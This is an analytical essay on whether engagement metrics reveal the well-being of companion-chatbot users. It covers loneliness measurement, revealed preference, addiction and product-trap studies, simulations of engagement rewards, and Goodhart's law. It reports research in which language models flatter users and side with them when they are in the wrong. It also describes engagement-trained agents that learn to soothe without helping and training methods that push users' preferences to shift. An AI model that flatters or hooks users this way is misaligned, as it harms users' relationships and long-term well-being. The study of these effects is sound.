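A scale is reliable if its questions give results consistent with each other and the same person gets similar results when taking it again. Single mood ratings are less consistent when repeated because moods vary. Suppose a user's evening ratings vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point slider. One rating then typically differs from that level by about 20 points, and the average of 16 independent ratings differs by about 5. Bad evenings tend to come in runs, so averaging helps less than this in practice.

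Reliability in this sense doesn't guarantee that a scale can detect change. Alma Economics reviewed 50 studies that tracked people's loneliness during a programme or activity. The UCLA scale was the most common, used in 21, but the literature gave no basis for deciding which scale best detects change in one person. The 18 British experts Alma Economics consulted described a large study of link workers in England, in which well-being improved but loneliness scores did not change. The programme may have left people as lonely as before, or the questions may have been too coarse to detect the difference.

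The experts also criticised scales that don't state a period, because one person answers about last week and another about the past year. Asking only how often someone feels lonely also ignores how strong the feeling is and how long it lasts, so a person with rare but severe loneliness can score lower than one with frequent, mild loneliness. Stigma leads some people to deny being lonely, particularly if the question uses the word. People may also be less open before they trust whoever is asking, or give flattering answers to help a programme they like. For a companion chatbot, these last two errors would bias reports in opposite directions, because users may admit to more loneliness as they come to trust it but report less as they grow fond of it.

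People's standards can change too. After a year alone, someone may say they "sometimes" feel lonely where they would once have said "often", even though they feel just as lonely as before. Quality-of-life researchers call this response shift. In adaptation, the feelings themselves change as a person gets used to a situation. Both can produce the same fall in a loneliness score. Even when loneliness really falls, it is hard to judge whether the user is better off, because the gap between the connection they want and the connection they have can close either when they find more company or when they stop wanting it. A hedonist would welcome either change if the user felt equally good, but someone who counts friendship as an objective good would see a loss in the second.

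Well-being is also hard to compare across cultures. Researchers developed the main loneliness scales with groups such as Californian students and older people in the Netherlands, and people elsewhere may have different ideas of how much contact is enough. WHO reports that 24% of people in low-income countries feel lonely, compared with about 11% in high-income ones. Poverty limits people's chances to meet, but treating the whole gap as a difference in loneliness assumes that the questions measure the same thing in both places. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (Docherty and Biega, 2022) raises the more basic objection that surveys of personal happiness treat well-being as an individual matter, whereas some traditions give more weight to duty and social harmony. The user who apologised might feel no happier and still think the most important thing had been put right.

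### Three reasons the variable is hidden

Well-being is hidden from a companion system partly because no sensor records it. Docherty and Biega took eight questions from a test for internet addiction and asked how each problem would appear in a platform's usage data. They thought only two were likely to show up: needing more and more time online, and repeatedly failing to cut down. The rest, such as lying to relatives about one's use or risking a job because of it, mostly happen outside the platform. Docherty and Biega did not test this on real logs, and addiction is only one threat to well-being, but minutes and clicks seem unlikely to reveal whether someone lied to a relative. A developer could learn more by sending mood surveys or reading users' call records. Docherty and Biega warn that collecting such data would be invasive, and do not recommend it.

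The system also cannot observe some effects on well-being because they haven't happened yet. When the user closes the app in shame, the apology is ten days off and the lunches are months away, so no instrument could record them that night, however intrusive. The experts consulted by Alma Economics advised following people for at least three to four months after a programme ends, because earlier results may reflect a temporary improvement. By then the user may also have changed jobs or fallen ill, so a developer who pays for the longer follow-up also needs to pay for a comparison group.

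People also disagree about what well-being is, and more data cannot settle that. A developer with a complete record of a user's life, including their mood at every minute and a friend's private thoughts, could tell whether the user was contented because of a lie, but not whether a contented, deceived person is as well off as a contented, undeceived one. Psychologists disagree too. Docherty and Biega cite a review that found 45 versions of eudaimonic well-being (roughly, living well by developing one's capacities), with 63 different measures between them. Data can show how often the competing definitions favor different replies. This may be rare, but when it happens, somebody has to decide which definition the reward should follow.

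### What a long session reveals

Even the question of who is lonely, which more data can help to answer, is harder than it looks from a usage log. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's users are lonely, and that on a given evening 60% of lonely users and 30% of the others have a long session. Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone having a long session is lonely:

P(lonely | long) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 46%

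Among 1,000 users, 180 of the 300 who are lonely have long sessions, as do 210 of the 700 who aren't. Lonely users are twice as likely to have a long session, but most users with long sessions aren't lonely, because lonely users are a minority. One of the 210 might be a novelist who enjoys spending the evening trying out dialogue for a character, and her log could show the same session times as a lonely user's.

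More evenings help only if they add new information. If the evenings were independent of each other once we account for loneliness, as in the earlier example of late-night messages, a second long session would raise the probability that the user is lonely to 63%. But the novelist comes back every night until the book is finished. Suppose instead that 60% of lonely users and 30% of the others always have long sessions, and everyone else never does. The probability then stays at 46% even after a hundred long evenings. The system needs a different signal, such as what the messages are about or a direct answer from the user. Identifying lonely users with confidence would still not show whether the session helped them.

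### Causes outside the conversation

Docherty and Biega's main objection is that both engagement metrics and appeals to self-control leave out the circumstances that already shape people's lives, such as income, housing, discrimination and family stress. Technology companies and their critics often focus on whether people spend their time online well, which leaves users responsible for fixing the problem by managing themselves. Docherty and Biega cite evidence that some people game heavily to escape existing problems, in which case cutting their hours takes away the escape without solving the problems. WHO's list of causes of loneliness likewise includes poor health, low income and a lack of places to meet.

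The apology in the example worked because the friend still lived nearby and the user had time for a weekly lunch. Another user could have the same conversation and make the same apology, but work nights and live two hours away. The friendship might then lapse even though neither the chatbot's replies nor the user's character was to blame. A reward based on each user's later loneliness would count the conversation as a success for the first user and a failure for the second.

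A chatbot may still help, and comparing randomly assigned groups can separate its effect from those of shift work and rent. Docherty and Biega also ask whether some systems should be built at all, which no such comparison can answer. Their objection implies a limit on what any reward can achieve, since a chatbot can only choose what to say. It can suggest going back to the choir, but if the last bus leaves before rehearsal ends, the user may stay lonely whatever the chatbot says.

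## Does continued use show that a person benefits?

Developers can't observe well-being, but they can see that someone opens a companion chatbot every evening when they could be doing something else. Revealed preference is the inference from what people choose to what they want or benefit from. Applied to a chatbot or a feed, the argument has five premises:

1. People choose what they expect to be good for them.
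2. Their expectations are roughly right.
3. Their choices are not compulsive.
4. The system does not alter what they want.
5. Their use has no effect on anyone else.

The conclusion is that more use means more benefit.

### The case for deferring to users

The argument that continued use shows benefit can hold even if its premises sometimes fail, as long as users are right more often than a developer who second-guesses them. Users have large advantages. They know how bad their day was, whether their sister is still awake to talk to, and what they would do if they put the phone down. After a hundred evenings with a chatbot, they have also had many chances to notice if it leaves them feeling worse.

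There is also a moral case for deferring to users' choices. An adult who wants to spend three hours inventing dialogue with a chatbot does not have to justify it to anyone. A developer who cuts the conversation short for the user's own good puts its view of a good life ahead of the user's, though philosophers have not settled what a good life is. Anderson and colleagues, who want chatbots trained for long-term well-being, acknowledge this concern and add that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it. They propose an opt-in mode in which the chatbot gives reasons when it disagrees and the user can overrule it.

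Avoiding paternalism is a good reason not to stop people from using a chatbot, but a weaker reason to reward the chatbot for use. A developer who trains for longer conversations changes the replies users get, assuming that longer conversations are better for them. If that assumption is wrong, respect for users' choices is no reason to keep training this way.

### Advice that people rate highly

Most people who open an app expect something good from it, though some are bored and expect nothing in particular. Whether their expectations are right depends on what they use it for. Someone can tell within a minute whether a joke was funny, but advice about a quarrel is harder to judge because its consequences come later and partly affect another person.

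Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice of this kind. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement with the user, or flattery. They first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one case from the study, in which someone asked whether it was okay to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply was that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and faulted the park. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

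Three experiments with 2,405 people in the US then tested how such replies affect their readers. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes, adapted from posts where Reddit readers had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or said the poster was in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether the researchers attributed it to a person or an AI.

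In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight exchanges. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers created two versions of the chatbot by instructing GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers combined these three answers into a measure of willingness to repair the conflict. The table compares participants who received flattering replies with those who received critical ones.

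| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, varying stated source | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they trusted the flattering chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. Flattering replies were less likely to mention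 the other person's point of view, which may partly explain why they made people less willing to make amends. Participants trusted a reply less and rated its quality lower when they were told it came from an AI, but neither that label nor a warm tone detectably changed how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the critical version may have made people more contrite than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version after finding that people often read neutral replies as approval. The conflicts in the live chat were also ambiguous, and some of the people the chatbot reassured may have been in the right. The live chat was the most realistic experiment, and it showed the smallest effect on willingness to repair the relationship. The researchers measured people's intentions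 after one conversation, not whether anyone apologised.

The ratings are a more direct problem for revealed preference because they resemble the data developers collect. If the user who mocked a friend's singing had talked to the flattering version, a thumbs-up and a return visit would have counted in that version's favour even if the user never apologised. So the premise that people's expectations are roughly right looks weak for advice about conflicts, though the experiments give no reason to doubt it for jokes, recipes or help with a spreadsheet.

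### An impulsive self and a reflective self

People can also know what is good for them and do something else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host takes this as a sign that the guest wants more and refills the bowl, but the guest, still eating, wishes the host would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been safe.

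Their model describes a user who scrolls through a feed one item at a time, with two selves sharing control:

- The reflective self gets an average value v from each item for as long as it wants to be there. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
- After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's span. On average it wants 1/(1 − q) items.
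- Each item also appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, the content's "moreishness". When it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop.
- Once the reflective self has had enough, the user stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, which cost W each and bring no value.
- Before opening the app, the reflective self foresees all this and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

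Adding up the two phases gives, for a user who opens the app:

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each. Only the moreishness changes in this table:

| Moreishness p | Average items viewed | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
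| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The company in this model wants only to help its users, but it treats session length as a measure of how much they benefit. If it made its feed steadily harder to stop using, sessions would grow by half while the benefit to the user fell to nothing. The user would then quit "cold turkey", with no earlier decline in use to warn the company.

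The revealed-preference argument still partly holds in the model. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and correctly predicts what will follow, so nobody in the model expects to be worse off for using it. Opening the app is therefore evidence of some benefit, though a person who stays longer doesn't necessarily benefit more.

A user can also spend more time and benefit less when the impulsive self plays no part. With the feed in the first row of the table, the user views 10 items and gains 5. If the items were worth only 1.2 each but the span were 0.95, the user would view 20 items and gain 4. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. A chatbot that asks five questions about a quarrel before suggesting how to word an apology may have the same effect. All five premises can be true of this user and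 the conclusion still false, because the user chose sensibly between the slow version and nothing, and had no quick version to choose.

Engagement remains a good guide under two conditions: no content is very moreish, and all of it is about equally valuable per item. If p never exceeds α, and v always lies within β of some common value v₀, then choosing the content with the longest sessions costs the user at most

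2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

compared with the best available content, where T is the average session length for that best content. With α = 0.1, β = 0.02, v₀ = 1.5 and T = 10, the loss is at most 0.57 out of a benefit of about 5. With α = 0.8, the possible loss is larger than the whole benefit, so the guarantee is worthless. Moreishness isn't always bad, either. If gripping content is also more valuable to the reflective self, benefit can rise along with session length for a while before it falls.

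A developer can't distinguish these cases by session length alone, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest some experiments. Suggesting a break in the feed should make little difference to people who still want to be there, but should prompt many of those who are merely hooked to leave. The developer can also check whether fewer people open the app as sessions get longer.

### Time that people would rather not spend

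*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) studied how much of people's use comes from the impulsive self, using data from about 2,000 American adults in 2020. It defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases use later, and self-control problems, in which people use something more than they would have chosen in advance. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

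To test for habit formation, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Such habits also cast some doubt on the premise that a system does not change what people want, and a system that learns from users' responses may change it in other ways.

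To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most users could not override a limit on the spot. Limits were optional, but 78% of the group set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

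Setting a limit is also a choice, so revealed preference can support conflicting conclusions about the same person, who opens Instagram at night and would pay in the morning to have it blocked. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the preferences people hold on reflection are the ones that count. Most participants kept their limits for weeks after finding out what living with them was like, which suggests that they still endorsed the plan. This is some evidence against the objection that people are too strict when they plan and know more in the evening about what makes an evening enjoyable.

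The 22-minute figure comes from a direct comparison between groups. Allcott and colleagues also built a model in which excess use today strengthens the habit later, and estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including how quickly habits fade. The participants had volunteered after seeing an advertisement, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys guided people through setting limits. An unexplained button in a settings menu would therefore probably have a smaller effect.

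Participants underestimated their future use by only about 4%, but many still scrolled for longer than they wanted, so the premise about compulsion is false for them.

Cutting back had only modest benefits. The payments raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression showed no detectable change. The time limits raised the index by 0.04, which could be due to chance. The researchers followed well-being for only a few weeks, but the results suggest that many of the unwanted minutes were a mild waste of time and did little serious harm.

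### Wishing that everyone would leave

Someone with perfect self-control can still use a product they wish did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens when a popular product makes life worse for people who don't use it. A student may join Instagram because everyone else on campus makes plans there. If only they quit, they would miss out on those plans, but they might be happier if nobody had joined.

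Let u(1, X) be a person's well-being if they use a platform that a share X of other people use, and u(0, X) their well-being if they don't use it. The usual measure of a free platform's value is u(1, X) − u(0, X), which compares using it with being left out. Whether the platform's existence benefits the person depends instead on u(1, X) − u(0, 0), which compares using it with a situation where nobody does. A person is in a "product market trap" when the first difference is positive and the second is negative.

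In 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues asked US college students to value four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students' answers could determine real payments and real deactivations, so exaggerating could cost them money. The final samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, who gave these average answers:

| Who would leave for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
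| Only the student | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, with all other participating students also asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students at their university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

So the average user wanted money to quit alone but would have paid for everyone to quit together. Users were divided: 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence. *Product market traps in social media*, by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that among users who wished the platform gone, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram kept using it mainly because they feared missing out. The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which students valued even when everyone would lose them, so a general dislike of technology companies doesn't explain the results.

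These figures probably make the trap look more common than it is among students in general. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who love a platform have more reason to refuse. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. How common the trap looks also depends on what users are asked. Although 60% of the TikTok users would have paid for a shared four-week break, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok.

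A private chatbot creates less pressure of this kind, because people don't miss social events by not having one. It affects other people through what users do after a conversation. The chatbot's usage log doesn't record the friend waiting for an apology in Cheng and colleagues' disputes. Anderson and colleagues point out that developers nearly always train and test on measures of individual users' satisfaction or engagement, which leave out such people.

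### Whose choices are a good guide

Many people do choose well. In *Digital addiction* (2026), a summary of their experiment for policymakers, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. For 22%, self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day to their use of the six apps. Even people who use something too much can be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at roughly $20 billion a year across American social media users, while estimates of a single platform's value to users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Those value estimates use the standard method, which Bursztyn and colleagues argue overestimates value when people join for fear of being left out.

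Continued use is fair evidence that a person gets something from a private product whose effects they can judge for themselves. It is much weaker evidence that they would benefit from using it more, particularly for the 13% of participants whose self-control problems added more than 100 minutes a day. A reward based on total minutes gives extra weight to these people, even though their use is the weakest evidence of what they want. Self-control problems added an average of 48 minutes a day across all participants, so that 13% accounted for over a quarter of the excess time, while the 22% with the least excess accounted for under 5%.

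Lowering everyone's use would be a poor answer because it would also take away time that people are glad to spend. Allcott and colleagues distinguish engaging features, which people would choose in advance to have more of, from addictive ones, which they would choose in advance to restrict. Both kinds lengthen sessions. A companion chatbot could find out whether its features are engaging or addictive by asking users in the morning how long they would like to talk that evening. If someone says half an hour and then stays for two hours, a reward based on minutes counts the extra 90 minutes as a success.

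## A simple model of a lonely user and a companion system

A developer can log 90 extra minutes of conversation but can't see how they affect the user. In a simulation, the programmer sets how lonely the user is and can track how that changes. In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated loneliness that drifts over time, with repeated short-term comfort adding to a variable that represents accumulated harm. They compared agents (the systems that respond to the user) trained on engagement with agents trained on long-term well-being. The agents trained on engagement learned to prioritize immediate relief and did not improve the user's underlying state.

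Adorno and colleagues assumed that repeated comfort does harm, so their simulation is not evidence that it does. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods to explain what simulations are good for. Schelling's model has almost nothing in common with a real city, but it showed that residents' preference for neighbours like themselves is enough to produce segregation. This makes the preference a possible cause of segregation in real cities, but doesn't establish that it is the actual cause. Similarly, Adorno and colleagues show that an engagement reward can teach a system to soothe people without helping them. Whether it does so in practice depends on how closely real users resemble the simulated one.

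Winecoff and colleagues contrast Schelling's model with a working scale model of San Francisco Bay from the 1950s. Army engineers calibrated the scale model's water flows against measurements from the bay, then used the model to judge a proposed dam. A developer who wanted to choose a chatbot's policy by simulation would need comparable measurements of real users.

### Three versions of one user

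A smaller model makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. The one below is an original illustration with invented numbers and is separate from Adorno and colleagues' simulation.

A user's loneliness, L, runs from 0 to 10 and starts at 6. Each evening a companion chatbot either comforts the user or encourages contact with other people. Comfort raises L by 0.5 the next evening, perhaps because a comforted user puts off calling their sister. Encouragement lowers it by 1. The chatbot's reward is the length of the conversation in minutes.

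Over five evenings of comfort, the user's loneliness rises by 0.5 each evening, from 6 on first arrival to 8.5 after the last evening. Over five evenings of encouragement, it falls by 1 each evening, from 6 to 1. The three cases differ only in how long the user talks.

| Case | Minutes per evening | First evening | Five evenings of comfort | Five evenings of encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Lonely users talk longer, especially when comforted | 6L with comfort, 3L with encouragement | 36 or 18 | 210 | 60 |
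| (b) Lonely users talk longer, whatever the reply | 6L | 36 either way | 210 | 120 |
| (c) Lonely users withdraw | 6(10 − L) | 24 either way | 90 | 180 |

In case (a), the system comforts the user whether its reward covers one evening or five. If it encouraged the user instead, the product would appear to be failing, because by the fifth evening the user would talk for only six minutes.

In case (b), a system that counts only tonight's minutes is indifferent. If it chose by tossing a coin, the user's loneliness would end at 4.75 on average, slightly lower than at the start. A system that counts all five evenings chooses comfort, because a lonelier user will talk longer tomorrow, and the user's loneliness ends at 8.5. The two systems have the same reward and the same user, so the worse outcome comes from looking further ahead.

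In case (c), the five-evening system encourages contact. The user talks for 24 minutes on the first evening and 48 on the fifth, and is much less lonely. The developer has done the same things as in case (b), and may be just as indifferent to whether the user has friends.

A single rule covers cases (b) and (c). Comforting the user tonight, rather than encouraging contact, leaves them 1.5 points lonelier on every later evening. Let k be the minutes that one more point of loneliness adds to an evening's use, m the number of evenings still to come, and d any extra minutes that comfort earns tonight. Comfort earns more in total if

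d + 1.5km > 0

In case (b), k is 6, so each later evening adds nine minutes to comfort's advantage, while in case (c), k is −6 and each later evening subtracts nine. A longer horizon therefore gives more weight to whatever effect loneliness has on use. Suppose comfort in case (c) also earned ten extra minutes on the night. A one-evening system would comfort the user every time and leave their loneliness at 8.5. A five-evening system would encourage contact for three evenings, then switch to comfort for the last two because too few evenings remained to make up the lost ten minutes, and the user's loneliness would end at 4.

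So if the system plans far enough ahead, whether the engagement reward helps or harms the user depends on the sign of k. We can't determine that sign from a usage log, because the log doesn't record loneliness.

The model makes a pessimistic assumption about comfort. If comfort instead lowered loneliness by 0.5 a day, five evenings of it in case (b) would earn 150 minutes and leave the user at 3.5. The engagement reward would still favor comfort over encouragement, which earns 120 minutes. The user would be less lonely than at the start, but lonelier than if the system had encouraged them. An engagement reward can therefore favor the less helpful of two helpful replies, which is a milder failure than making someone worse off and probably harder to notice.

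### Users who differ

Some users may respond to loneliness as in case (b) and others as in case (c). If a share q of users are like case (b) and one policy has to serve everybody, five evenings of comfort earn an average of 90 + 120q minutes and five of encouragement earn 180 − 60q. Comfort earns more when q is above one half. The withdrawn users of case (c) then get comfort too, and they gradually stop using the app and end up lonelier than when they started.

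A system that could tell the two groups apart would comfort the users who cling to it and encourage the users who withdraw. In this example, better information about users would help only those who withdraw.

There is some evidence for each sign. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* points towards cases (a) and (b), since people who felt less socially connected went on to use social chatbots more, though the analyses were exploratory. *Loneliness biases social engagement decisions*, which reports two online studies with 6,517 people, describes loneliness as a risk factor for persistent social withdrawal. This supports case (c) only weakly, because it concerns contact with people, and someone who avoids people may find a chatbot easier to face.

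The effect of comfort on loneliness is just as uncertain. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that sustained use of Character.AI was correlated with spending less time with people in person, but this does not show which caused the other.

Heavy use can also wear users out, so that their engagement falls along with their well-being. *Learning to Take a Break* models each user with two hidden states, drive and interest, which balance each other according to predator-prey equations from ecology. Too much use risks burning people out and driving them away, so a platform that wants long-term engagement has a reason to learn when each person should take a break. This protects users only if exhaustion would make them use the platform less. The system would have no reason to suggest a break to someone who could scroll all night for years without tiring.

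### How far ahead a system really looks

Developers train most chatbots on one reply at a time, which should help with the long-horizon problem in case (b). As Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) explain in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, a learner that pursues only its present reward gains nothing by changing its users, because the reward from the change comes later. But they also found that apparently harmless changes to the training method can remove this protection.

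In one test, Krueger and colleagues had an agent repeatedly play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting earned more reward in the current round, while cooperating raised the reward available in the next. An agent that maximises only its current reward should always defect, and simple learning methods generally produced that behaviour. The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Some agents then cooperated, because the replacement step compared learners after many rounds and so favoured those whose earlier choices had increased their later rewards.

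Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed whose recommendations could change users' interests. Population-based training made those interests drift earlier, faster and further than ordinary training did. They built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the finding concerns how strongly each training method exploits it.

Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a chatbot and keep the one people use most. Meta tested versions of its AI characters for a week at a time. In case (b), a comforting version and an encouraging one would earn the same reward on the first evening. Over seven evenings, the comforting version would log 315 minutes and the encouraging one 126, so a week-long test would select the comforting version even if neither had been trained to optimize for anything beyond a single reply.

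Repeated retraining has the same effect, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Many recommenders predict a long-term metric for each item, show the items with the highest predictions, and retrain on the results. Retraining evaluates the current policy's long-term performance, and choosing the items with the highest predictions improves the policy. Repeating these two steps is a standard way to solve a reinforcement learning problem. The paper suggests treating the longest period covered by any of the metrics as the system's effective horizon. A companion chatbot that developers keep retraining to predict thirty-day retention would then have a horizon of about a month, even though it picks one reply at a time.

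A short horizon doesn't fully protect users either. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes changed with what a feed showed them. They compared those changes with the changes that random recommendations would have caused. On this measure, the long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the short-horizon one, but both pushed users towards the same tastes.

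### Effects that build up

In the worked model, each evening of comfort has the same effect however many came before it. Economists who study addiction often use a "stock" instead, which past consumption fills and time drains:

S_{t+1} = (1 − δ)S_t + C_t

Here C_t is consumption on day t and δ is the share of the stock that fades each day. If someone talks to a chatbot for an hour a day and δ is 0.1, the stock rises towards ten hours, reaching 1.9 hours after two days and five hours after about a week. A two-day test would therefore miss most of any harm that depended on the stock. If the user stopped, the stock would take about a week to halve.

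In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of this model to two datasets of viewing records from short-video platforms, including about a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers. They found that watching at first made people want to watch more, but after a peak they tired. This first phase, which the researchers call the addiction phase, lasted an average of 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 in the other.

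These curves come from real behaviour, which is better than using invented users. But Xu and colleagues calculated a video's value to the viewer from the predicted chance of a click and the share of the video watched. Their model describes how use leads to more use within a session and contains no measure of harm, so a person who had found several good cooking videos in a row could produce the same curve.

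### One module for use, another for leaving

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users who can form bad habits and tried to design a feed that prevents them. Two kinds of control guide each user. Habitual control repeats whatever has paid off before. Goal-directed control learns what tends to follow from each action and plans ahead. The user values action a in situation s at

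Q(s, a) = βQ_goal(s, a) + (1 − β)Q_habit(s, a)

where β sets how much planning counts. Suppose habit values opening the feed at 10, while planning foresees a wasted evening and values it at −5. With β at 0.2, the combined value is 7 and the feed looks attractive. With β at 0.8, it is −2.

Relying too heavily on planning can also make addiction more likely in such models. Fiore, Ognibene and colleagues (2018), in *A Multilevel Computational Characterization of Endophenotypes in Addiction*, simulated drug use with the same two kinds of control, planning and habit, and found that a strong imbalance toward either one made addiction more likely. They assumed that the drug distorts planning as well as habit, so a user who relies on planning can plan how to get the next dose. Livella and colleagues attribute addiction in their simulation to the dominance of habit and the difficulty of exploring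 the environment.

The simulated user can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or use the feed. A brief visit can turn into a long one (a 50% chance in one example), and long use can have harmful after-effects. In some situations, short visits do little harm.

The recommender has two modules. The engagement module receives +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. The disengagement module receives +1 when the user avoids content and −1 for prolonged use. Each module learns which content brings it the most reward, giving recent results more weight because users change. As a baseline, Livella and colleagues used a recommender with two engagement modules and no disengagement module.

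They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each user configuration, then classified behaviour in blocks of 200 steps. "Healthy" users followed the best long-term policy, and "addicted" users chose short-term rewards too often. "Balanced" users alternated between the feed and healthy activities, and "uncertain" users had no dominant strategy. The simulations covered three populations, for whom most, some or little of the content was addictive.

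With the baseline recommender, which was rewarded for engagement, users who found most content addictive usually became addicted, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left the feed for healthier activities. Balanced use was rare.

Replacing one engagement module with a disengagement module reduced addiction and made balanced use more common, but over time many users left altogether. Slowing the engagement module's learning helped because it gave the disengagement module time to adapt and discourage long sessions. Paired training, in which every interaction updates both modules, worked best. It made balanced use more stable and substantially reduced addiction across the populations. The design still worked with 16 content options instead of four, though some addiction persisted under difficult conditions.

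Livella and colleagues acknowledge that their data are synthetic, their users are simplified, and their simulation leaves out social interaction. Their disengagement module also learns entirely from use. It helps in a simulated world where long sessions lead to harm, but it could harm the user in case (c) of the worked model, because the effect of penalising engagement depends on the sign of k just as much as the effect of rewarding it does. In case (c), five evenings of comfort produce half as much use as five evenings of encouragement, so a system rewarded for less use would comfort the user and leave them at 8.5.

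The results of a simulation also depend on how researchers define the outcome. Winecoff and colleagues set out to replicate a simulation of whether recommenders make people's behaviour more alike than an ideal recommender would. The original simulation compared pairs of users whom the algorithm judged to have similar tastes. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true tastes, which is just as reasonable and changed one line of code out of hundreds. Every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did under the original pairing, but two of them made users less alike under the new one.

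How success is defined can also change which response is better for the lonely user. Encouragement does better in all three cases if success is measured by loneliness after five evenings, but comfort does better in all three if success is measured by how soothed the user feels at the end of each conversation and comfort soothes more.

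## Why a correlated proxy can still fail when optimised

Suppose reviewers follow up a hundred replies from a companion chatbot and find that the ones that kept people talking were mostly the ones that helped them. Rewarding engagement could still fail to make the chatbot more helpful, because the correlation describes the replies it sends now, and training will change those replies.

This is a case of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. Many measures remain useful as targets, and a developer can't tell from either wording when one will fail.

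### Three kinds of reply

An invented example shows how a strong correlation can mislead. Each reply has an engagement score, which the reward model predicts perfectly, and a benefit to the user, which the reward leaves out.

| Reply | Share of candidates | Engagement | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.5% | 6 | 6 |
| Dull | 49.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Emotionally hooking | 1% | 10 | −5 |

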